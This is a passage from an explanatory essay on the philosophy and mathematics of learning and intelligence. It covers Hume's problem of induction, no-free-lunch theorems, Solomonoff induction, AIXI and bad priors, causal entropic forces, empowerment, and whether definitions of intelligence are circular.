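| Heavy | Thick | held | holds | holds |
| Light | Thin | held | holds | holds |
| Heavy | Thin | not tried | holds | fails |

Both rules fit the records perfectly, and repeating the same three crossings would not distinguish between them. The courier might prefer Rule A because it is simpler, or Rule B because weight tends to break thin ice, but neither reason comes from the table.

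The problem gets worse as descriptions include more features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million kinds of crossing. A courier who had tried all but 30 of them would still face more than a billion ways to fill in the rest.

### Hume's problem of induction

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates it with his example of bread. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because past loaves have. Hume held that this inference relies on a principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He then argued that nothing can support the principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot support it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since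 it always has been already relies on the principle.

Hume accepted that people make such inferences and that the inferences usually succeed. He attributed them to custom, a natural instinct that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that although every inference needs some assumption, there need not be one assumption that every inference needs. The courier has to assume something about ice and vans, not about nature as a whole. This avoids Hume's circle but starts a regress, because the assumption about ice needs support from another inference, which has its own assumptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less worrying than the circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, though they agree that real inquiries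 work with local assumptions.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* gives Hume's problem a mathematical form. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published it in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If every possible rule connecting inputs to labels is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs that were not in the training data.

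The bridge shows why. Four kinds of crossing with two possible results each make 16 possible worlds. These form eight pairs, and the two worlds in each pair differ only in the result of the fourth crossing, which the courier hasn't tried. Any method that predicts the fourth result from the other three gives the same answer in both worlds of a pair, so it is right in only one of them, and therefore in exactly eight of the 16 worlds.

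The theorem applies even to absurd methods. In *cross-validation*, a researcher sets aside part of the data, tests several algorithms on it and keeps the best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst, yet over all possible rules it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the result to science. The inputs are ways of setting up an experiment, the rule is the laws of physics, and the training data are the experiments so far. If one scientist's theories predict new experiments better than a rival's in some universes, they do worse in others, even if all those universes would have produced the same data so far.

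Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all rules as equally likely because this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the odds for an unseen case stay fifty-fifty whatever the learner has observed. They see no reason to believe this about the actual world. Wolpert replies that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing it. He adds that knowing that the real weighting is unequal does not help anyone choose an algorithm unless they also know which rules it favours.

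The dispute matters less than it seems, because a weaker result needs no weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. A courier who always predicts "holds" after three safe crossings is wrong if Rule B is true, while one who always predicts "fails" is right. The choice between these predictions has to be based on something other than the data. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concludes that anyone who uses such a method in the real world implicitly assumes something about the physical universe.

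Even if a preference for simple rules has worked on a hundred other bridges, the courier still has to assume that this bridge resembles them. Ebtekar and colleagues show that one can treat each past problem as a single data point in a larger learning problem, and the same counting then applies.

### What every learner starts with

A learner needs at least four things before it can learn what its actions lead to. One is a way to describe states, because a courier who recorded only the colour of the van could never discover either rule. The form of the description also matters, as it did for the orbit networks.

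A learned model also needs an inductive bias. The bias is often implicit in the algorithm's design, but some algorithms take it as a separate input. A Bayesian learner, for example, needs a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Without one, it produces no answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that taking the bias as an input changes what the no-free-lunch results imply. We can't prove that a Bayesian learner will do well in every world, but we can prove that it does as well as possible if its prior is right. There is no such justification for doing the opposite of what the learner recommends.

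The learner's data must include interventions, preferably its own, since observations alone rarely determine what an action would cause.

Finally, a learned model needs a measure of error. Wolpert's theorem holds when every wrong answer counts equally, but Wolpert (1995) notes that some algorithms do better than others on average under different measures, such as squared error. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner that guesses 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that always guesses ½ has an error of 0.25. The second learner has no more information about the world than the first, so its lower error is due to the choice of measure.

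None of these four things is a law of the system, so an engineer can supply them all without knowing how much weight the ice will bear. But the bias has to suit the system's laws, or the learner will generalise wrongly even from good data.

### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that starts with as little bias as anyone has managed. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

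Let x be the data so far, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Let U be the *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out, the prior probability of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

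Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is b is then

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

where xb is the string x followed by b.

Suppose the data are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs print them. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%.

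*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives a limit on how much worse a weighted mixture of this kind can predict than any predictor in it. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log₂ q bits whenever it gave probability q to what then happened, so that a fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of one bit. If a predictor has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the mixture, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 100 bits, however long the data continue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that Solomonoff's method shows general learning is possible, since it assumes only that the world has some structure, without specifying which.

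That is still an assumption, because the guarantee is of little use if no program predicts the data well. The method suits a world that a computer could generate, and Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature is like this.

The method also requires more than any computer can do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. A second program could run the first and, at each step, output whichever bit the first gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The first program would never learn to predict the resulting sequence, so no program can learn to predict them all. People can build approximations, but Sterkenburg notes that every working prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of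 machine and limits, so the advice to approximate the ideal gives an engineer little guidance.

The third assumption is the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. On another machine, the program that switches to endless 1s might take 5 bits and the one that repeats 01 might take 10. The same data would then give a 97% probability that the next bit is 1. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so the choice changes the length of the shortest description of any data by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference can determine the prediction after six observations, though it matters little after a billion.

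Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative, so they let the reference machine consult all the information the learner already has, such as its software and stored data, and favour programs that are short given that information. They prove that a rival can substantially outpredict this learner only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data. No realistic alternative with the same starting information can do much better, which is a good reason to use the method, but this does not guarantee accurate predictions. The learner must also be given its starting information, and they note that for an AI program, an engineer determines what it can consult.

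### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. At each step his ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action a and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If its horizon ends at step m, its choice at step t is

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that output those percepts when they receive those actions.

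The argmax picks the present action. The Σ after it sums over every percept that might follow, the next max picks the best action after each of those percepts, and so on to the horizon. The term in brackets is the total reward along each path, and ξ is the path's weight. AIXI treats every program as a possible world, ignores those that conflict with its experience, and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will also choose well later. This is the courier's expected-utility formula over many steps, with ξ in place of the true transition probabilities.

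*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists AIXI's core assumptions as a computable environment, Solomonoff's prior, and a horizon or some other rule for discounting later rewards. AIXI is also impossible to compute, and it is much more sensitive than a predictor to the choice of reference machine.

### An ideal agent with a bad machine

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some reference machines make AIXI behave very badly. For any policy that a computer can carry out, however poor, they construct a trap world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable machine, the trap world has a very short program and therefore a large weight in AIXI's prior.

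Suppose the trap world has a weight of 0.5 and all the ordinary hypotheses together have 0.05. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent reasons as follows:

1. The trap world is ten times as likely as the ordinary hypotheses, so its probability is 10/11.
2. If the agent departs from the policy, it gets nothing in the trap world and at most 1 per step otherwise. The expected reward is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
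3. If the policy is likely to earn more than that, the agent follows it.
4. The trap world and the ordinary hypotheses predict the same results for an agent that follows the policy, so nothing it observes changes their relative probabilities. It faces the same choice at the next step.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will keep following it and earn an average of 0.33 per bit, although tossing a coin would earn 0.5.

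This machine gives the ordinary hypotheses only a twentieth of their usual weight, as if each program were about 4.3 bits longer. A pure predictor would lose at most about 4.3 bits in total from this, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. It might never recover, because the trap-world hypothesis leads it to avoid the only actions that would produce evidence against that hypothesis.

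In another of their constructions, every program begins with a code that determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions at each step of the agent's life. All the codes have the same length and so the same weight. The two actions are therefore equally likely to have any given effect, and AIXI has no reason to prefer either. This works only if the agent's lifetime is finite and the machine's designer knows how long it is.

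Both machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. One could require a short program that translates between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a method that averages over many machines. If the average includes all the universal ones, the method yields the same class of priors as Solomonoff's, so someone still has to choose how to weight the machines.

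Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that did this would eventually test the trap, but a single test would be fatal if the trap were real. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

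### Who supplied the bias?

An engineer who chooses a good bias has usually learned from experience which biases work, and that learning needed a bias too. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) traces this regress back to evolution. People learn many of their biases during their lives, but only because they are born with others. Those came from evolution, which is itself a kind of learning to which the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

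Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures. Each is born with a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Each day the creatures receive a new input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, the survivors are no better prepared for a new input than their ancestors were. On the fourth day one in 19 survives, just as on the first.

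A very small bias at the start changes this. Suppose one creature in a million copies its input, and the rest have random rules. Each day, 18 out of 19 of the random creatures die, and none of the copiers do. After five days, copiers make up about 71% of the survivors, and about 73% of those survivors live through the sixth day. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started with such a bias, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others.

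This suggests that the regress might end in processes that don't predict anything. Chemistry is one, and natural selection, which only removes what fails, is another. Someone who wires a cart at random and keeps the version that reaches the lamp doesn't need to predict anything either. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) gives a similar account of engineering, in which the biases of today's networks result partly from researchers keeping, over successive conferences, the methods that worked on "the world as it happens to be". If so, a good bias can exist without anyone having predicted that it would work.

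The objection is that blind processes succeed only in worlds that are regular enough for them to work. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that a single mutation usually leaves an organism far better off than random DNA would. If similar organisms did not tend to have similar chances of survival, evolution would not work. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores of a problem's possible solutions always produces another problem in the set. They consider this unlikely for the problems people meet in practice. For instance, shuffling the heights of a landscape would destroy its slopes, so taking small steps uphill would no longer help.

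### What must be known and what must be true

The objection is correct that a learner must have a bias that suits the world, but the learner doesn't have to know that the bias is suitable. The copiers survive because copying is the right response and because some creatures did it from the start, and no creature has to know either fact. In the same way, a courier who is wary of heavy loads on thin ice will do well if weight does break thin ice, whether or not the courier can justify the suspicion.

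This leaves Hume's problem unsolved. He asked for a reason to expect that inferences from experience will keep working, and a bias that happens to fit the world does not provide one. Hume called the agreement between human instinct and the course of nature a kind of "pre-established harmony".

It does answer the narrower question about laws. With learning, nobody has to state the laws of a system in advance. The learner still needs a bias that suits those laws, and blind processes can produce one if the world is regular enough. But a learner with an unexamined bias may have no warning of where it will fail. Suppose the creatures had to return x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19. For the inputs 4, 8 and 11 this gives 4, 8 and 11, so the first three days would go exactly as before, but any new input on the fourth day would kill every copier.

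## Intelligence defined as keeping options open

AIXI cannot choose an action until someone has specified a reward. Some researchers have looked for a definition of intelligence that mentions no reward or goal. They start from the observation that some situations are better than others whatever one wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that most people would rather have a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be free than imprisoned. In both cases, the preferred situation leaves more options open.

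In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of a process that "attempts to maximize future freedom of action". *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) gives the equation behind this claim. The equation includes the system's dynamics, the rules by which the system changes, but no goal.

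### The entropy of possible futures

A *path* is one complete course of events from the present state x to the horizon, τ. *Causal path entropy* measures how varied the possible paths are. For a system that moves in separate steps, it is

S(x) = −Σ Pr(path | x) log₂ Pr(path | x), summed over all paths that start from x.

This is the formula Conant and Ashby used, applied to whole futures instead of single outcomes. Their ideal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, whereas the *causal entropic force* pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

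F = T_c ∇S

Here ∇S is the direction and rate of the steepest increase in path entropy, and T_c sets the strength of the push. Wissner-Gross and Freer use an integral instead of the sum because their systems move continuously.

Suppose a particle is in one of five cells in a row and the horizon is two steps. From an inner cell it steps left or right with equal probability, and from an end cell it can only step inwards. Four equally likely paths start at the centre, so the path entropy there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. From the second cell, the particle goes to the end and back with probability ½, or to the centre and then left or right with probability ¼ each, so the path entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. From an end cell, the first step is fixed and the second has two equally likely results, so the path entropy is 1 bit. Path entropy increases towards the centre, so the force pushes the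 particle that way.

If the central cell is a trap that the particle can never leave, the only path from that cell is to stay there. Its path entropy therefore falls to 0, and the force pushes the particle away from it. Changing the walls instead can remove the force. If a particle that steps into a wall stays where it is for that step, every step from every cell has two equally likely results, so every cell has the same path entropy.

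| Rules of motion | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle steps inwards from the ends | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The same, but cell 3 is a trap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Particle can step into a wall and stay put | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three versions use the same formula and the same row of cells. Their answers differ because Pr(path | x) differs, and calculating that probability requires the rules of motion. When the next state depends only on the present one, Pr(path | x) is the product of the transition probabilities along the path.

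Wissner-Gross and Freer say that the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, as in an endless row without walls, or as the horizon shrinks to zero. It also vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one possible path.

### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to four simulated systems. In the simplest, a particle in a box moved towards the centre, the point farthest from the walls.

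In another example, a pole hung from a cart that could move from side to side. The force acted only on the cart, whose movement swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. They suggest this happened because the cart can easily tip an upright pole to any other angle. Spinning the pole would also have taken it through many angles, but it would always have turned in the same direction, which limits the variety of paths.

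The remaining two imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stood for an animal, a small disc for a possible tool, and another small disc for an object inside a tube too narrow for the large disc. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool into the tube. The tool knocked the object out, and the large disc could then push the object around.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each push down on a handle at one end of a string. The string ran around a bar that held an object out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and friction so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They chose the starting positions so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. The force acted on each disc independently. The discs lined up, pulled together and brought the object within reach.

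These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart, the force had to be strong relative to the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle.

In every case the computer already had the dynamics. The researchers gave their software, Entropica, models of the situations it faced, according to Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge that agents outside a simulation would need a substitute for these models, and suggest that such agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from "learned models of their world".

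### Made-up physics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in *The New Yorker*. In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) reports their objection that the physics is "made up", since real particles do not appear to behave this way. Davis added that he and Marcus judge a theory by how much it can explain or compute, and care little whether it fits into one short equation.

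Ball partly defends the paper, noting that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different law, and that this can show which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also considers the paper itself fairly modest. But he agrees with Marcus and Davis about a promotional video for Entropica, which said the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball asks whether the software had really made money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation.

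The tool puzzle raises the same doubt as Braitenberg's carts, which an onlooker might call timid or aggressive. The simulation contains three discs, and the experimenters interpret one of them as a tool. The result shows that a rule with no stated goal can produce a useful sequence of actions, but not that animals use tools for the same reason.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises a more technical objection. He shows that in any version with separate time steps, if random noise is equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same in every state, so the force is zero. He says the published examples all have such noise. Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on boundaries to make some states better than others, but Kappen replies that a particle bouncing off a wall follows a mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken, so the variety of paths is unchanged. The bottom row of the table is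 a simple example.

Kappen allows that a force could arise if the walls absorb the particle, and that hidden variables might explain the two puzzles, though not the box or the cart. Path entropy becomes infinite in continuous time. One can measure it relative to a reference motion instead, but the paper does not specify one. If Kappen is right, the published formula does not explain the simulations, and some unstated detail of the dynamics must have produced the results.

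### A force or a decision rule

One can read the formula as describing a physical force. A particle subject to a causal entropic force would move to the centre of its row without any knowledge of entropy, just as a stone falls without any knowledge of gravity. Path entropy depends only on the present state and the rules of motion, so the future would not have to act on the present. Someone could calculate the five values in advance and build a floor that slopes down towards the cells with more path entropy, and a ball would roll to the centre.

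On this reading, the definition does not assume that anything makes predictions, because Pr(path | x) describes how the world behaves, whether or not anyone knows it. But there is no evidence that such a force exists in nature. Ball notes in an earlier account of the paper that the researchers simply imposed it on their particles. Whoever built the sloping floor would have done the predicting, like the designer of a thermostat. If natural selection produced the behaviour instead, the formula would describe what the surviving animals do, but not how they do it.

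The formula can also serve as a decision rule, in which an agent estimates the path entropy of nearby states and moves towards the highest. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that navigate this way. They need a way to predict, and the rule is only as good as their predictions. An agent that didn't know about the trap would still value the central cell at 2 bits and walk into it.

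The charge of presupposing prediction is therefore correct for the decision rule but not for the physical force. The decision rule matters more for explaining how an agent copes with a situation that neither it nor its ancestors have met. Inside Science reports that the proposal requires a system to predict future histories very quickly. This requirement makes the definition circular only if predicting already takes intelligence.

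### Empowerment

Eight years before the causal entropic force, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, had proposed a similar measure based on what an agent can do. They treat its actions as messages sent into the world and its later sensor readings as the messages received. *Empowerment* is the most information that the readings could carry about the actions:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)], taken over all ways of choosing the actions,

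where A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the actions are known. If each sequence has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

Suppose an agent in the row of cells can see which cell it is in and can go left, go right or stay at each of two steps. From the centre it can reach all five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. From the second cell it can reach four, which gives 2 bits, and from an end it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. If the centre is a trap, an agent there can reach only that cell and has an empowerment of 0, while an agent in any other cell has about 1.6 bits.

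Empowerment and path entropy differ when the future is varied but out of the agent's control. If the floor is so slippery that the agent moves left or right at random whatever it chooses, the centre still has a path entropy of 2 bits, but its empowerment is 0. Empowerment also counts only influence that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the firing, but it does not count towards the person's empowerment if the person never perceives any result.

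Like path entropy, empowerment depends on the dynamics, which enter through the probability of each reading given each sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues specify that these must be probabilities under intervention. They also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which a poor world model can distort. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent and its surroundings. On this view, an agent can have options without knowing it. To seek states with more options, it needs an estimate of its empowerment or a habit that happens to lead to those states.

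Sometimes knowledge changes how much control an agent has. Suppose an agent can press "up" or "down", but the controls are reversed in half of all cases. If the agent cannot tell whether they are reversed, its empowerment is 0 bits, because each button is equally likely to move it up or down. Its empowerment rises to 1 bit if it can tell.

But control does not always require knowledge of the present state. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that prediction and control can have different requirements. Suppose eight lamps each have an "on" button and an "off" button. To remember which lamps are lit, an agent needs 8 bits of memory. To set the lamps to any chosen pattern, it needs actions that can produce all 256 patterns, but it can ignore the lamps' previous settings. It still has to know what the buttons do, or follow a policy that came from trying them.

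That information does not have to take the form of a separate world model. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity from records of what agents did and what happened next. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to visit states from which they can strongly influence the future, using empowerment as the reward.

Under a related proposal, the *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent seeks variety in what it actually does as well as in what it could do. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes that agents act to make their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible, and treats rewards such as food as a means of staying in motion. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains, such agents avoid states that end further variety, so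 they would also avoid the trap. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) includes the transition function in its formula for the principle's objective.

Another weakness of these measures as definitions of intelligence is that people often give up options to get what they want. A courier who cared only about keeping options open might never hand over the parcel. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with little control. They propose empowerment as a motive for agents with no specific task, and as a guide to which situations tend to be useful.

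### Making unlikely futures likely

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, puts prediction into the theory openly. He starts from the premise that an intelligent system must model the world with itself in it, and measures intelligence by how much the system raises the probability of futures that are rare but valid. "Rare" means unlikely if the system did nothing, and "valid" means acceptable by some standard, such as a sentence that makes sense or a program that runs. If V is the set of rare and valid futures, P₀ is probability without the system's influence, and P is probability with it, the measure is

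lift = [P(V) − P₀(V)] / P₀(V).

In a long row of cells, a particle that moves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending ten cells to the right of where it started after ten steps. If that is the only valid result, an agent that gets there every time has a lift of 1,023. The agent always takes the same path, so its path entropy is zero. The two measures can therefore reward opposite behaviour.

Chattopadhyay's main theorem limits the lift that a system can achieve:

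lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ

Here α is the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of a future it has identified. The *fidelity* Φ is the share of the rare and valid futures, weighted by their original probability, that the system's internal simulation identifies as targets. If α is 50 and Φ is 0.5, the lift is at most 24.5. With the same α, a lift of 39 would require a fidelity of at least 39/49, or about 80%. A companion theorem shows that high fidelity is nearly enough for high lift, provided the simulation contains a policy that can make the identified futures more likely.

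The proof has three steps:

1. The identified futures make up a share Φ of the set's original probability, and each becomes at most α times as likely.
2. The theorem assumes that the other futures in the set become no more likely than before.
3. The probability of the whole set therefore grows by a factor of at most αΦ + (1 − Φ). Subtracting 1 gives the limit.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption in the second step, which excludes a system that makes good futures more likely without having identified them, such as a cart that someone wired at random and kept because it reached the lamp. Chattopadhyay also calculates the lift and the fidelity inside the system's own simulation, so a simulation could have perfect fidelity in this sense and still be wrong about the world. He treats the lift a system actually achieves as a separate matter. He shows that a system that raises the odds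 only of futures it has identified must identify enough of them, which is a narrower result than showing that every successful system simulates itself.

His own examples include successful systems that need no simulation. He estimates the following lifts:

| System | Estimated lift |
|---|---|
| Gas left to itself | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 |
| GPT-5 writing a sentence | about 6 × 10¹³ |
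| Expert human writing a sentence | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maxwell's demon, in one example | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed. It does only this task, yet it scores far above a human writer because its result is so improbable. The scale is therefore a poor measure of the range of things a system can do.

The scores also depend heavily on the chosen baseline and standard of validity, as Chattopadhyay acknowledges. For the human score, he takes an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ meaningful English sentences and treats them all as equally likely at the outset. He counts 10 million as exemplary, based on 2,000 great books with 5,000 sentences each, and assumes that an expert who sets out to write an exemplary sentence almost always succeeds. The human score is the first number divided by the second. GPT-5 gets an eighth of this because its prose was slightly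 more predictable, at 0.74 bits per character compared with 0.77 for the human books, a difference of 3 bits over 100 characters. Nobody judged the quality of its sentences. If he had counted 100 million sentences as exemplary, both scores would be a tenth as large.

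## Whether definitions of intelligence by success or prediction are circular

Chattopadhyay's scale, like most formal definitions of intelligence, rates a system by what it achieves. A natural complaint is that achieving things takes intelligence in the first place. Step by step, the charge is:

1. Intelligence is the ability to choose actions that have good results.
2. To choose such actions, an agent must predict what they will lead to.
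3. Predicting well is itself intelligence.
4. The definition in step 1 therefore defines intelligence by intelligence.

The same reasoning would rule out a good definition of strength, the ability to lift heavy weights. People need powerful muscles to lift them, and having powerful muscles is being strong, so the definition would seem circular. But muscles are only how people lift things, and the meaning of "lifting 100 kilograms" doesn't include them. A 100-kilogram weight weighs the same whether an athlete or a forklift raises it, and anyone can check that it has left the ground without knowing what a muscle is.

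Step 2 is likewise a claim about how agents choose well. If it were true by definition, Richens and colleagues would not have needed a theorem to show that agents with many goals must contain a world model. It is also false as a claim about every agent, since a thermostat gets good results without predicting anything. Step 3 is doubtful too, because Kelvin's machine predicted the tides and hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

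### Four possible complaints

Someone who calls these definitions circular might still have a sound objection, because people use the word for several different faults:

- *A circular definition* uses the notion it defines, openly or through its own terms. Nobody could apply it without already knowing what intelligence is.
- *An infinite regress* arises if every account of how an agent predicts well mentions a part that predicts well, and the account of that part mentions another, without end.
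- *An unstated presupposition* is something people need in order to apply the definition, such as a goal or a way to predict, that the definition leaves out.
- *An empty explanation* only renames the thing it should explain. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleeping power, and the examiners applaud.

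A definition that isn't circular can still explain nothing. "A poison is a substance that kills in small amounts" correctly identifies arsenic as a poison but does not explain how it kills.

### Definitions that lean on the word

Some definitions of intelligence are circular. The Open University's teaching material on artificial intelligence lists circularity among the faults of textbook definitions. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines intelligence partly as "the ability to understand and learn well". Scientists have no settled definition of understanding either, and an attempt at one might well mention intelligence.

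The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter (2007) object in *Universal Intelligence* that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. That makes Terman's definition incomplete, but it is circular only if the best account of abstract thinking mentions intelligence.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), dismisses the definitions given by dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". This is too sweeping. Walter Bingham, a psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection, defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and an observer can often tell whether an animal has solved one, such as opening a latch, without relying on any idea of the human mind.

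In *Defining intelligence* (1983), John McCarthy defended a kind of circular definition. He expected the concept of intelligence to be "mutually recursive" with others, such as understanding, belief and goals. None of these concepts would have its own test, and only the whole group would connect with behaviour. He compared this to physics, which does not define a charmed quark by an experiment that detects one directly. Terms that depend on one another can be legitimate, as force and mass are in Newton's mechanics, but only if the theory containing them makes testable predictions.

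### What counts as a goal

McCarthy's best-known definition is simpler. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes strength, speed and equipment, so a courier who buys a faster van achieves more without becoming more intelligent.

McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" could be circular, depending on what the computational part includes. Asked whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures "we want to call intelligent". The definition is circular if the computational part includes only those procedures. Including every computation that helps to achieve a goal avoids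 the circularity, but then even a very simple program has a little intelligence. McCarthy might have accepted this, since he was willing to call programs with well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

The word "goal" is harder to define. It is not obvious that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, even though it does so. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Richard Sutton takes his answer from Dennett, who held that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer approaches it. Someone living in the house does best to think of the thermostat as wanting a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires. Sutton's paper *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020) therefore adds that a system counts as achieving goals if an observer can understand it better by its results than by how it works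 inside.

This addition does seem to presuppose intelligence, because only an observer with some intelligence can understand anything. To decide whether a system is intelligent, we would have to ask whether it has goals, then whether an observer understands it better as having goals, and then whether that observer is intelligent.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) suggests a way to avoid the circularity. Suppose one person has to describe a system's behaviour to another in as short a message as possible. The message should mention what the system wants, and how good it is at getting it, only if this makes the whole message shorter. Describing a coin that always lands heads in terms of wants doesn't shorten the message, because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads". Message length is measured in bits, which can be counted without judging anyone's intelligence.

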